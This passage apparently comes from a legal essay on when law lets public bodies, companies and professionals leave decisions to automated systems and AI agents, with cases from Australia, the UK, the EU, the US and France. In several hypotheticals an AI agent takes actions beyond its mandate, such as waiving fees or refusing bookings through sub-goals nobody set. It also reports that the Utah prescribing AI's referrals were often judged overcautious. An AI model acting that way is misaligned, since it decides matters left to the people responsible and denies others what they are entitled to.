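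*Pintarich* is weaker authority on automated decisions than it might seem, because the tax office had not set up its computer to decide anything about interest, and the majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue. But under the majority's reasoning, if the agent writes to a patient waiving $4,000 in fees and no official has considered the application, the hospital could later maintain that it never made a decision. A patient whom the agent turned down could make the same argument, but she would only have to wait again for a decision.

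Kerr's test protects patients better, and it is close to how the tribunal in British Columbia treated Air Canada's chatbot. However, it would require public bodies to accept some generous mistakes. That seems fair where, as in Pintarich's case, an official had the power to grant what the letter promised.

### Deeming provisions

Legislatures can avoid the argument with a deeming provision, a clause that treats a system's output as the decision of a named official. Australia has had one in its social security law since 2001. Huggins cites a journalist's 2017 count of 29 provisions that let computers make decisions. In 2024, the Attorney-General's Department found 46 instances of primary legislation authorising automated decision-making. Some of these provisions only grant authority, while others add safeguards.

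One of the newest such provisions is section 59B of Australia's NDIS Act. The scheme, which spends more than $50 billion a year, funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Parliament passed the amending bill on August 19, 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists late Senate changes, none of which concern automation.

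Under section 59B, only the scheme's chief executive may arrange, in writing, for computer programs to take administrative action under listed provisions. The minister can add to the list. The programs must run under the chief executive's oversight, and the law treats anything they do under the arrangement as the chief executive's own act "for all purposes".

Those three words bind the agency as well as the participant. The agency can't do what the tax office did and escape a decision by pointing out that nobody thought about it. A participant has the same rights of review as if a human had made the decision, but the section creates no new ones. If the chief executive is satisfied that the program's decision is not "correct or preferable", he or she may replace it with another that takes effect from as early as the date of the original.

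The section also covers what it calls evaluative determinations, where someone exercises a discretion, makes a judgement or has to be satisfied of something. Section 59D largely prevents a program from using its own judgement to make them. The chief executive must first issue a public instrument that works as a decision tree. For example, the outcome is always yes if circumstances A, B, C or D are present, and always no if E, F, G or H are present. Every circumstance has to be objective enough for a program to identify, and any other case goes to a human. The Parliament of Australia document gives the example of a claim for cheap, routine equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's existing plan.

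A program under section 59B may therefore apply a decision rule but may not make one. The section might allow an AI agent to work out for itself how to confirm that a wheelchair cushion is on the approved list, but it does not allow the agent to decide partway through that cushions from a certain supplier need a closer look before approval.

A deeming provision also covers only what the official arranged for the system to do. Section 59B would probably not have helped Pintarich even if tax law had included an identical provision, because nobody had arranged for the letter template to decide on interest. The same problem could arise at the hospital. Suppose the director arranges for the agent to check incomes, and the agent adopts the sub-goal of telling an obviously deserving patient that the fees are waived. The legislature has not deemed that message to be anyone's decision.

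The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note*, last updated in March 2026, advises Australian departments on how to request clauses that authorise automated decisions. It says that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation, and that the clause must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The note weakens this requirement slightly by also allowing the nominee to be a body with its own legal personality. Departments that want to automate discretion or judgement should first seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department, and they can expect parliamentary committees to ask whether the system will apply fixed criteria too rigidly.

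Critics still think the NDIS provisions are too permissive. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, were baffled that the bill would allow automated decisions in such a sensitive area with so few safeguards. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that Santow, a former human rights commissioner, also predicted that automated NDIS decisions would be harder to review. The formal rights of review are unchanged, so whether he is right depends on how review works in practice. A participant challenging a decision has to work out whether the program misread the facts or the decision tree itself is wrong, and may need a lawyer if the problem is the tree.

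### Robodebt and the wrong rule

A deeming provision treats a named official as having made a decision, but it can't make the decision valid if the official had no power to make it, as Australia found out with the Robodebt scheme.

From 2015 the government used income records from the tax office to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for much longer periods, often a year. If a person did not supply payslips or other details, the system treated the total as if it had been earned in equal fortnightly amounts.

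Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing in the other half, when she was on benefits and truthfully reported no income for 13 fortnights. A system that averages her income over the year assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200 (a simplified rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid $400 in each of those 13 fortnights and owes $5,200, although she owes nothing.

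The law allowed the government to recover only debts that existed, and an average was not evidence of a debt. The government conceded this in *Amato v Commonwealth* in November 2019. The Federal Court declared by consent that the material before the decision-maker could not support the conclusion that Deanna Amato owed the alleged debt. In practice, the scheme had also left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

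Throughout this period, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act let the department head arrange for computers to make decisions. That power did not make the income averaging lawful, because an official who averaged incomes by hand would have acted just as unlawfully. Automation did make the error far more damaging. At one stage the system was starting about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year. Santow and Sacher put the number of people affected at half a million and the eventual cost to taxpayers at about $2 billion.

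Robodebt involved no AI agent, and its rule never changed, which made it possible to show that the rule was wrong for everyone at once. Suppose the hospital's agent finds gaps in patients' income records. It might decide to fill them with an average in 60 of the 900 files and ask for payslips in the rest. The error in those 60 would be the same as Robodebt's, but no line of code would contain it, and a patient's lawyer would have to find it one file at a time.

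### Where the Australian reforms stand

In 2023, the royal commission into Robodebt recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The framework would provide a clear path to review and let independent experts examine business rules and algorithms. The commission also suggested a body to audit such systems. The government's consultation on a framework closed in January 2025, and in mid-2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead the framework's development.

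Meanwhile, a new controversy had broken out over aged care. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool had classified older people for funding, using data from human assessors who could not override it. iTnews reports that the health department received 834 requests for internal review, and that some people whose health had worsened were given a lower level of support. The Senate passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement. The government followed with a fix, but it applies only to cases that are "clearly incorrect", according to *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement by independent MP Kate Chaney.

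Chaney introduced her own bill on September 7, 2026. It would set one standard for the whole federal government, including human oversight and override for high-risk decisions and a right to fast review. According to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), an entry on a legislation-tracking site, the bill would also generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgements, with exceptions. It would regulate automation that other statutes authorise but would not authorise any itself, so the 46 scattered provisions would still matter. OPAX lists no stage after the day of introduction, and bills from outside the government rarely become law.

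Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) asked in May for a legislated framework and for consistency among the existing provisions. For now, people may not know that one of these provisions applies to them. The information commissioner's office looked at the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they were automating them.

### The United Kingdom and New Zealand

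In the United Kingdom, a government lawyer might argue that no statute is needed because the *Carltona* principle, under which the law treats an official's act as the minister's own, extends to computers. The court's two reasons for the principle, ministers' workload and their responsibility to Parliament, apply just as well when a department uses software. Since the principle doesn't involve delegation, it doesn't obviously matter that software can't be a delegate.

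*Carltona* is difficult to apply to an autonomous system because it assumes somebody in the department exercised judgement. The court in 1943 expected ministers to answer to Parliament if they gave important work to an official too junior for it, and a minister can't assess a program's seniority or experience. The principle also doesn't apply where a statute requires a particular person to act. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a tax tribunal held that a penalty was invalid because a computer had imposed it and the statute required an officer to do so.

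Parliament fixed the problem in the same way as Australia. The Finance Act 2020 lets the tax authority do, by computer or otherwise, anything that tax legislation empowers its officers to do, and treats this as always having been the law. Parliament had already provided in 1998 that a computer could make social security decisions if an officer was responsible for its operation. It would probably not have needed these provisions if everyone had been confident that *Carltona* covered machines.

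The law reform programme that the Law Commission of England and Wales announced in 2025 includes a project on automated decisions in the public sector. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a September 2026 report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found the law that applies to AI "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them.

New Zealand also authorizes automated decisions statute by statute. Its Customs and Excise Act 2018 lets the chief executive of the customs service approve an automated system for specified decisions, provided that the system is under the chief executive's control and is reasonably reliable, and that a person can have a decision reviewed without undue delay. Reliability is a sensible requirement, but it is harder to establish for the hospital's agent than for a customs program that applies a tariff table. The program's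 results can be checked against the table. To test the agent, someone would first have to decide what the right answer was in a few hundred fee-waiver cases.

### Germany's exclusion of discretion

Germany instead has a general rule, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act. Since 2017, it has allowed a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion here means a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment is leeway in judging whether those conditions are met. Examiners have this leeway when they mark an exam paper, so a court won't re-mark the paper.

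German tax law lets a tax office issue an income tax assessment entirely by machine, because the tax follows from the figures. But if a taxpayer writes something in the return's free-text field, an official has to look at it. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act similarly requires authorities that use automation to consider relevant facts a person has raised that the automatic process would miss.

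The director's power to waive fees "in special circumstances" would fail the test in section 35a because the director may choose whether to waive them. An agent could still prepare the files for a human decision. A later statute could make an exception, since section 35a is itself an ordinary statute, but the exception would have to comply with the constitution and with EU rules such as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation.

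### The American case for letting machines through

US law starts from a more permissive position. Federal courts presume that an agency may delegate its powers to subordinates unless the statute indicates otherwise, but they presume the opposite for outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), an appeals court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to leave certain decisions about telephone competition to state regulators. The court accepted, however, that outsiders may gather facts and give advice.

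Software is neither a subordinate nor an outsider, but *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that delegating to it can still be lawful. Courts distrust delegation to private parties because those parties may pursue their own interests, and an algorithm has none. Humans must also write a machine-learning system's objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise, which is more precise than many of the instructions Congress gives to agencies. And officials keep the power to change the system or switch it off. The paper therefore sees machine learning as closer to a measuring instrument than to a delegate.

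One reply is that officials may not be making the policy choices. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *Procurement as Policy* (2019), pointed out that agencies often buy these systems, along with policy choices in the design that no official made or noticed. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), argued that automation undermines the reason for having agencies. Legislatures give agencies broad powers, and courts respect their judgements, because agencies are supposed to have expertise and to respond flexibly to events. An agency that hands its judgement to a program weakens its claim to those powers and that respect.

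Coglianese and Lehr's argument is strongest for the systems they had in mind, such as a model that ranks restaurants by how likely they are to fail an inspection. It applies poorly to the hospital's agent. The developer set the objective functions used to train that agent's language model, and none of them covered fee waivers. The director supplied a sentence in English, and the agent worked out the rest. A human still wrote the goal, but it lacks the mathematical precision that Coglianese and Lehr relied on.

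The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) suggests a safer arrangement. A private company had produced the financial projections used to set a charge on telecommunications firms. The Court upheld the scheme, stressing that the company was subordinate to the commission, which made the final decision. An agency could make the same argument about an AI agent if officials actually reviewed its work, though that would be difficult if they had 900 files to finish by the end of the month.

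### Fettering, and what may be worse

Even if a statute authorises the hospital's system, the director's power is still a discretion, and there is a long-standing objection in public law to exercising discretion mechanically. An official fetters a discretion by narrowing it in advance with fixed criteria, so that applicants whose cases deserve individual attention never get it.

The law allows public bodies to use criteria when exercising a discretion. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), a department with a discretion to subsidise industrial equipment had refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, because a department with a great many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it resembles a rule, as long as it still listens to anyone with something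 new to say.

A conventional program has trouble meeting that condition. If the hospital's software waives fees for every patient with an income below $30,000 and refuses everyone else, it can't consider that a patient who earns $31,000 has just lost her house. The hospital can fix the problem by sending such cases to a human, as the NDIS decision tree does. A statute can also remove the problem by making the fixed criteria binding, because the official then has no discretion left to fetter. This may well be true of the aged-care tool, in which case its assessors perhaps had a weak legal complaint, even though they had strong grounds to object to its results.

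An AI agent that plans each case separately seems to avoid the objection that automation is too rigid. It can read a letter about a lost house, ask for the bank's repossession notice and treat the case as exceptional. It can therefore respond to individual circumstances better than a program with an income threshold, and possibly better than an official tired from reading hundreds of files.

But the agent gets this flexibility by making judgments the statute left to the director, such as deciding that losing a house counts as special and losing a car does not. A director who sets a fixed threshold exercises the discretion badly, by deciding once for everyone, but one who relies on the agent may not have exercised it at all. The legal objection is then abdication, and in Australian federal law, as AGS explained, an abdicated power is not validly exercised.

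Abdication is the worse of the two faults, partly because it is harder to correct. A patient can challenge a $30,000 threshold by showing that it exists and that nobody would consider departing from it. If an agent had no settled threshold, she would have to show what it treated as important in her case and whether it treated other people the same way. Two patients with identical circumstances might get different answers because the agent happened to ask one of them for more evidence. French constitutional law already bars the state from deciding individual cases solely with algorithms that can revise their own rules without human control.

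Human delegates also use personal judgement, and public law tolerates the resulting inconsistency. But a statute allows the power to be delegated to them, and they can be questioned about a decision and moved to another job if their answers are poor. A legislature could put an AI agent in the same position, but it would have to do so explicitly. A clause that only deems the agent's output to be the director's decision would not settle what the agent must take into account or how anyone could check that it had.

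Under current law in most of these countries, the director can take the more modest step of letting the agent choose how to collect the evidence and recommend an outcome, while the director or a human delegate decides each application. The agent still has some influence over the result, because if it never asks for a patient's repossession notice, the case will look ordinary to whoever signs the letter.

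## Decisions that companies and professionals may not leave wholly to a system

A public hospital's director needs a statute before software can waive patients' fees, but the owners of a private clinic can buy gloves themselves, send a manager or use an AI agent, because the law generally leaves people free to choose how they exercise their own rights. In *Bevan v Webb* (1901), the English Court of Appeal let partners use an agent to inspect their firm's books, even though the statute gave that right to the partners. Only a few acts, such as swearing an oath, are too personal to delegate.

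The clinic loses some of this freedom when a decision seriously affects another person, when the decision-maker holds a power for someone else's benefit, or when the activity needs a licence.

### Serious effects on another person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have a legal effect on a person or a similarly significant effect. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. If Mona, the agent that ran the café in Stockholm, had rejected job applicants by itself, Article 22 would very probably have applied.

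The article allows such decisions in three cases: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Glove orders fall outside these rules because they don't decide anything about a person. But suppose a clinic in Dublin tells its agent to reduce unpaid bills, and the agent stops booking appointments for anyone who owes more than €200. That significantly affects a patient with a chronic illness. Article 22 depends on how the decision affects the patient, whether or not anyone at the clinic planned to automate it, so a company that gives an agent a broad goal can break the rule through a sub-goal it doesn't know about.

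### When a score is already the decision

A company might try to stay outside Article 22 by leaving the last step to a human or to another company. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the second approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

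The court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. Since the score played a determining role in whether people got credit, producing it was itself an automated decision.

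The judges worried that if only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know it. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a "right", so a company can breach it even if the person has not objected. They left the German court to consider whether German law authorised the scoring.

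The ruling concerned two organisations, and the court stressed that three parties were involved, so it less clearly covers a manager who nearly always follows the recommendations of the company's own AI agent. The gap in explanations is smaller there because one company controls both the software and the decision. But the court also reasoned that a later human step shouldn't disguise a decision software has in effect already made, and that reason applies equally to the manager. A regulator could reach the same result by finding that the manager's involvement was a formality.

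### What "meaningful human involvement" demands

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local councils, quotes the European regulators' guidelines, which say that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture" and that the person must have "the authority and competence to change the decision". The report also lists what persuaded an Austrian court that an organisation's decisions were not solely automated. The organisation trained its advisers to make independent assessments, routinely checked results, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people affected, who had a right to an independent review.

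By that standard, the humans who reviewed the AI agent Luna's recommendation to dismiss a shop worker needed the power to keep the worker on. They also needed to examine the basis for Luna's warnings, for example by checking the shift records or hearing the worker's explanation.

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate things like a person's health, reliability or performance at work. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

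The same statute has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Parliament could have made such an opportunity sufficient for everyone else, but it chose different words. An employer who could have overruled the software but never looked at the file should therefore fail the stricter test.

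### How the UK loosened the rule

The 2025 statute also changed the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Since February 5, 2026, a UK company has been able to make most significant decisions by software alone on nearly any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change does not apply retroactively.

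Stricter limits remain for sensitive information, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. A company that uses such data needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that requires the decision. A clinic in Leeds could let an agent reject applicants for a receptionist's job based on ordinary CVs, if it provided the safeguards, but it would have to meet one of these stricter conditions before letting the agent use diagnoses to choose which patients to drop.

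Shoosmiths point out that organisations used to have an incentive to involve a human before the decision, because that kept them outside the ban. Now they can often involve one afterwards instead. This change matters because someone has to ask for a human review. An applicant who assumes the rejection was routine and doesn't reply will never have a person look at their application.

### Powers held for others

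Company directors run a business that isn't their own, and trustees manage property for beneficiaries. The law lets both get help, since few could do the work alone, but they must still exercise their own judgement.

In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia held that directors of the shopping-centre group Centro had breached their duties by approving accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the auditors had missed the error. The directors could use advisers, but had to read the accounts themselves and compare them with what they already knew about the company's debts.

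In the English case *Turner v Turner* (1984), trustees signed deeds distributing family property because the man who set up the trust put the documents in front of them. They didn't realise they had any choice. The court set the deeds aside because the trustees had never considered whether to exercise their power. The majority in *Pintarich* reasoned similarly that the tax office's letter was not a decision because no official had reached a conclusion. Trustees who sign whatever an AI agent proposes risk having their deeds set aside for the same reason, and a grandchild who received money under such a deed might have to give it back.

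A clinic's board can't approve a merger or the annual accounts just because an AI agent recommended them. It can still let software buy gloves, since boards have always left purchasing to employees.

Scholars disagree about how much further boards should go. Petrin, in *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019), expects software to replace human directors eventually. Armour and Eidenmüller, in *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), think this would happen first in subsidiaries with very limited functions. The important legal questions would then be what goal a company had given its software, and how to protect outsiders if the software broke the law in pursuing it. Enriques and Zetzsche, in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nerd Fallacy* (2020), doubt that better technology would make boards obsolete. Boards exist partly to deal with conflicts of interest, and the people who choose and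 configure the software have such conflicts too.

Enriques and Zetzsche seem right about any software that management controls. If the chief executive sets up an AI agent that then recommends the chief executive's pay, the shareholders still need a sceptical director. But Armour and Eidenmüller's emphasis on goals is useful even under existing law. An agent told to "raise profits by 10 percent" is left to choose between closing a branch and raising prices. If that choice is important enough to belong to the board, directors who approved only the target have not done their job, because they have not exercised their judgement on either option.

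A narrower dispute is whether the law protects directors who rely on an AI agent's advice. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care. Its statute refers to an expert as a "person", so directors who rely directly on an AI agent may not be protected. They would be safer relying on an employee who had checked the agent's advice and could answer questions about it.

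### A licence to drive

People without a licence may not drive or prescribe medicine, even for customers who are willing. In such fields, a legislature or regulator can license the delegation of the work to an autonomous system.

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister may authorise a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally without a human watching the road in order to step in. It must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The authorisation specifies the self-driving features and where and when they may operate, for example only on motorways and in good weather.

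Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The entity must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. Some vehicles also need a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who can take over. While the car is driving itself, that person generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives. The car can issue a "transition demand", a warning that gives the user time to take control, after which the user is responsible for the driving again. A licensed operator must oversee the vehicle on journeys without a user-in-charge.

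The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, for example if the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test or the company stops meeting its requirements. The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond. Regulators can also fine the company or order it to fix a problem, and giving them false safety information is a crime. An injured person doesn't have to wait for any of this, because under a 2018 statute the car's insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. As of June 2025, the government aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

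A self-driving car sets sub-goals constantly. It might decide to pass a parked van and let an oncoming bus through first. The authorisation doesn't list these sub-goals and doesn't need to, because they are all part of driving and the regulator can judge them by the same standard. The authorisation would not cover a sub-goal of another kind, such as signing the owner up for a charging subscription, which would fall under ordinary contract law.

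### A licence to renew prescriptions

A 2024 Utah statute lets the state's AI office suspend particular legal requirements for a company that wants to test an AI product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for Utah residents. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title, and the system went live in January 2026.

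It can renew only what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only drugs on a list of 192. The list runs from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It leaves out controlled substances, and the system may not change a dose or start a new treatment. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or label.
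2. The system checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription and refers the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule has changed.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

A doctor checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says doctors check only 10 percent of cases in the middle phase, which would be much looser than the agreement requires. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any stage.

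The state's medical licensing board heard about the agreement only after the system was live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend the programme immediately, arguing that patients who get refills without an assessment can stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day on the grounds that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and added that the board's role was advisory (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026).

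In May, the state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31 percent of the referrals overcautious. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, and that at least one of the two doctors approved in 97 percent of cases.

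These are decent results for a new system, but the 97 percent figure is biased upward. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known about a new symptom if it had failed to ask. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently. The state has begun its own review.

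The remaining 3 percent will matter more when doctors check fewer cases. If the system issued 1,000 renewals a month at the same rate, about 30 would be renewals neither doctor would have approved on the information available. A 5 percent sample would catch one or two of these on average, and a 10 percent sample would catch three. That may be acceptable if the doubtful renewals are for melatonin, but less so if they are for flecainide.

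After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The pilot was still in its first phase in its seventh month.

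### Who answers in Utah

Doctronic accepted full responsibility for monitoring and operating the system, and the agreement preserves any legal claim an injured patient may have against the company, though the patient would still have to prove that claim in court. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI system takes on the same responsibility (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI.

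Utah also agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, if they have no direct contact with the patient. Britain similarly protects the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car. But its statute also makes a designated company responsible for the driving and requires an insurer to pay the victim, while Utah's patients have a less certain route to compensation.

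Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, but this protects less than a licence would.

The state can end the agreement more easily than a British minister can withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. Either side may terminate it at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic loses its legal protection when it receives notice. Otherwise the agreement lasts 12 months from signature and may be extended once, by up to a year.

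### Could a licence cover an open-ended goal?

Both schemes license a bounded task. The British one couldn't license "get my mother to her appointments this year", because it tests how a vehicle drives. Utah's AI office can waive rules in any industry, but its agreement with Doctronic bars the company from using the waiver for any service outside its proposal. In October 2026, the state added three more pilots, for first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). They could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). A care plan leaves the system more to choose than a refill does, but it still covers only one kind of treatment.

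The law licenses people to pursue open-ended goals. A doctor who wants to lower a patient's blood pressure can order tests, change the medicine or talk about the patient's job, and the licence doesn't limit the doctor to a list of 192 drugs. Eric Bressman, a physician quoted by TechTarget, has called for a licensing framework for AI tools that increasingly function like clinicians. A regulator who took up the idea would have to replace several safeguards that make a doctor's licence work. Medical schools and hospitals watch a doctor handle varied cases for years, and a doctor who misuses the freedom can lose their career.

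Testing would be the main difficulty. Utah can measure agreement between the AI and the doctor because both answer the same question, whether to renew this drug for this patient. If an agent's goal were to keep a patient's blood pressure under control for a year, doctors could assess each change of dose. But they might have no agreed standard for assessing a letter from the agent asking the patient's employer for shorter shifts, and a reviewer who saw only prescriptions wouldn't know about the letter.

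A regulator could partly allow such delegation by licensing a goal together with a closed list of actions. An agent might be free to plan a patient's care for the year, provided that it only ordered certain tests and adjusted five named drugs within set ranges, and left everything else to a doctor. This would restrict the agent's actions but not its planning, which is roughly what Britain does for a self-driving car that chooses its own way around a parked van.

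Even a closed list of drugs doesn't determine how the system decides. After doctors called many of its referrals overcautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The 192 drugs would stay the same, but some patients whom the system now sends to a doctor would get their pills without seeing one. Under the agreement, the state must approve amendments to Doctronic's proposal in writing, but the proposal already provides for continuous improvement and regular updates to the clinical guidelines, so it is unclear whether a more lenient threshold would need new approval. Mello has warned of such "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start.

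## Systems that change the rules they apply

A more lenient threshold for renewing prescriptions would change Doctronic's decision rule. University admissions in France show how much such a rule can affect who is selected. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective institute, ranks applicants with its own software. The ministry's standard tool uses grades, while the institute's also uses how far a student's grades exceed the class average and favours scholarship students. In 2023, students from a national outreach programme made up 19 percent of those who qualified under the institute's rule, against 3 percent under the ministry's. The figures come from *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), a report by France's Defender of Rights, an independent authority that handles complaints about public services.

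Vincent Tiberj, the professor who designed the software, defends its criteria as "a sociological choice", and a rejected applicant can at least argue with him. If the software had adopted the same criteria on its own between two admission rounds, no person would have chosen them, and the change might have gone unnoticed.

### The French bar on self-revising algorithms

In 2018 the French parliament let public authorities make more kinds of individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that checks statutes against the constitution.

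The senators argued that an authority that decides by algorithm gives up its power to assess each person's situation. They thought self-learning algorithms were even worse, because the authority cannot know which rules produced a decision when the system revises its own rules. The constitution also gives the prime minister the power to make regulations. The senators said that letting an algorithm define its own rules would abandon that power to software, and that nobody could publish the rules beforehand or guarantee that they were lawful.

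The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*. It held that the law let a public authority assess people by algorithm only under rules and criteria that the controller (the body responsible for the data processing, here the authority itself) had defined in advance. It concluded that the government had not given up any power to make regulations, because the algorithm could apply only existing law.

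The court also relied on three conditions that an authority must meet before it uses an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision:

1. The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features if the person asks. If it can't do this without revealing a protected secret, it can't decide by algorithm alone.
2. The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which must then reconsider without relying solely on the algorithm. A judge who hears a later challenge can demand details of how the algorithm works.
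3. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The ban on sensitive data would be enough to stop an AI agent from deciding many fee waivers alone. A French public hospital can't let software alone decide an application that mentions the patient's cancer treatment, even if the software's rules never change.

Finally, the court considered the controller's duty to keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it. The controller must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The court therefore concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the controller's control and validation.

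The bar covers algorithms that are *capable* of revising their rules, so a system can fall under it before it has revised anything. But an authority can use a learning system if it validates what the system has learned. For example, it could let software work out a better rule, provided an official tested and approved the rule before the software applied it to anyone.

The duty to explain is a slightly odd basis for the bar. A system that revises a short list of criteria and logs each change may be easy to explain, while a large neural network that never changes may be almost impossible. The senators' argument about authority supports the bar better, because under it a rule must be made by somebody entitled to make it, even if everyone can understand the rule.

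Taken literally, that argument would rule out most machine learning, including models that never change after training. As *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* explains, a machine-learning algorithm defines its own rules, although people choose its goal, training data, labels and measures of success. The court's treatment of revisions suggests that the controller can still have "defined" those rules in advance. If validation is enough to make a revised rule the authority's own, it should also be enough for the first version.

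### Cameras that learn

The court returned to learning systems in May 2023, when it reviewed a law passed ahead of the Paris Olympics. The law let software analyse live images from surveillance cameras and drones at large events, as an experiment until March 31, 2025. The Paris police relied on more than 41,000 cameras, far too many for officers to watch.

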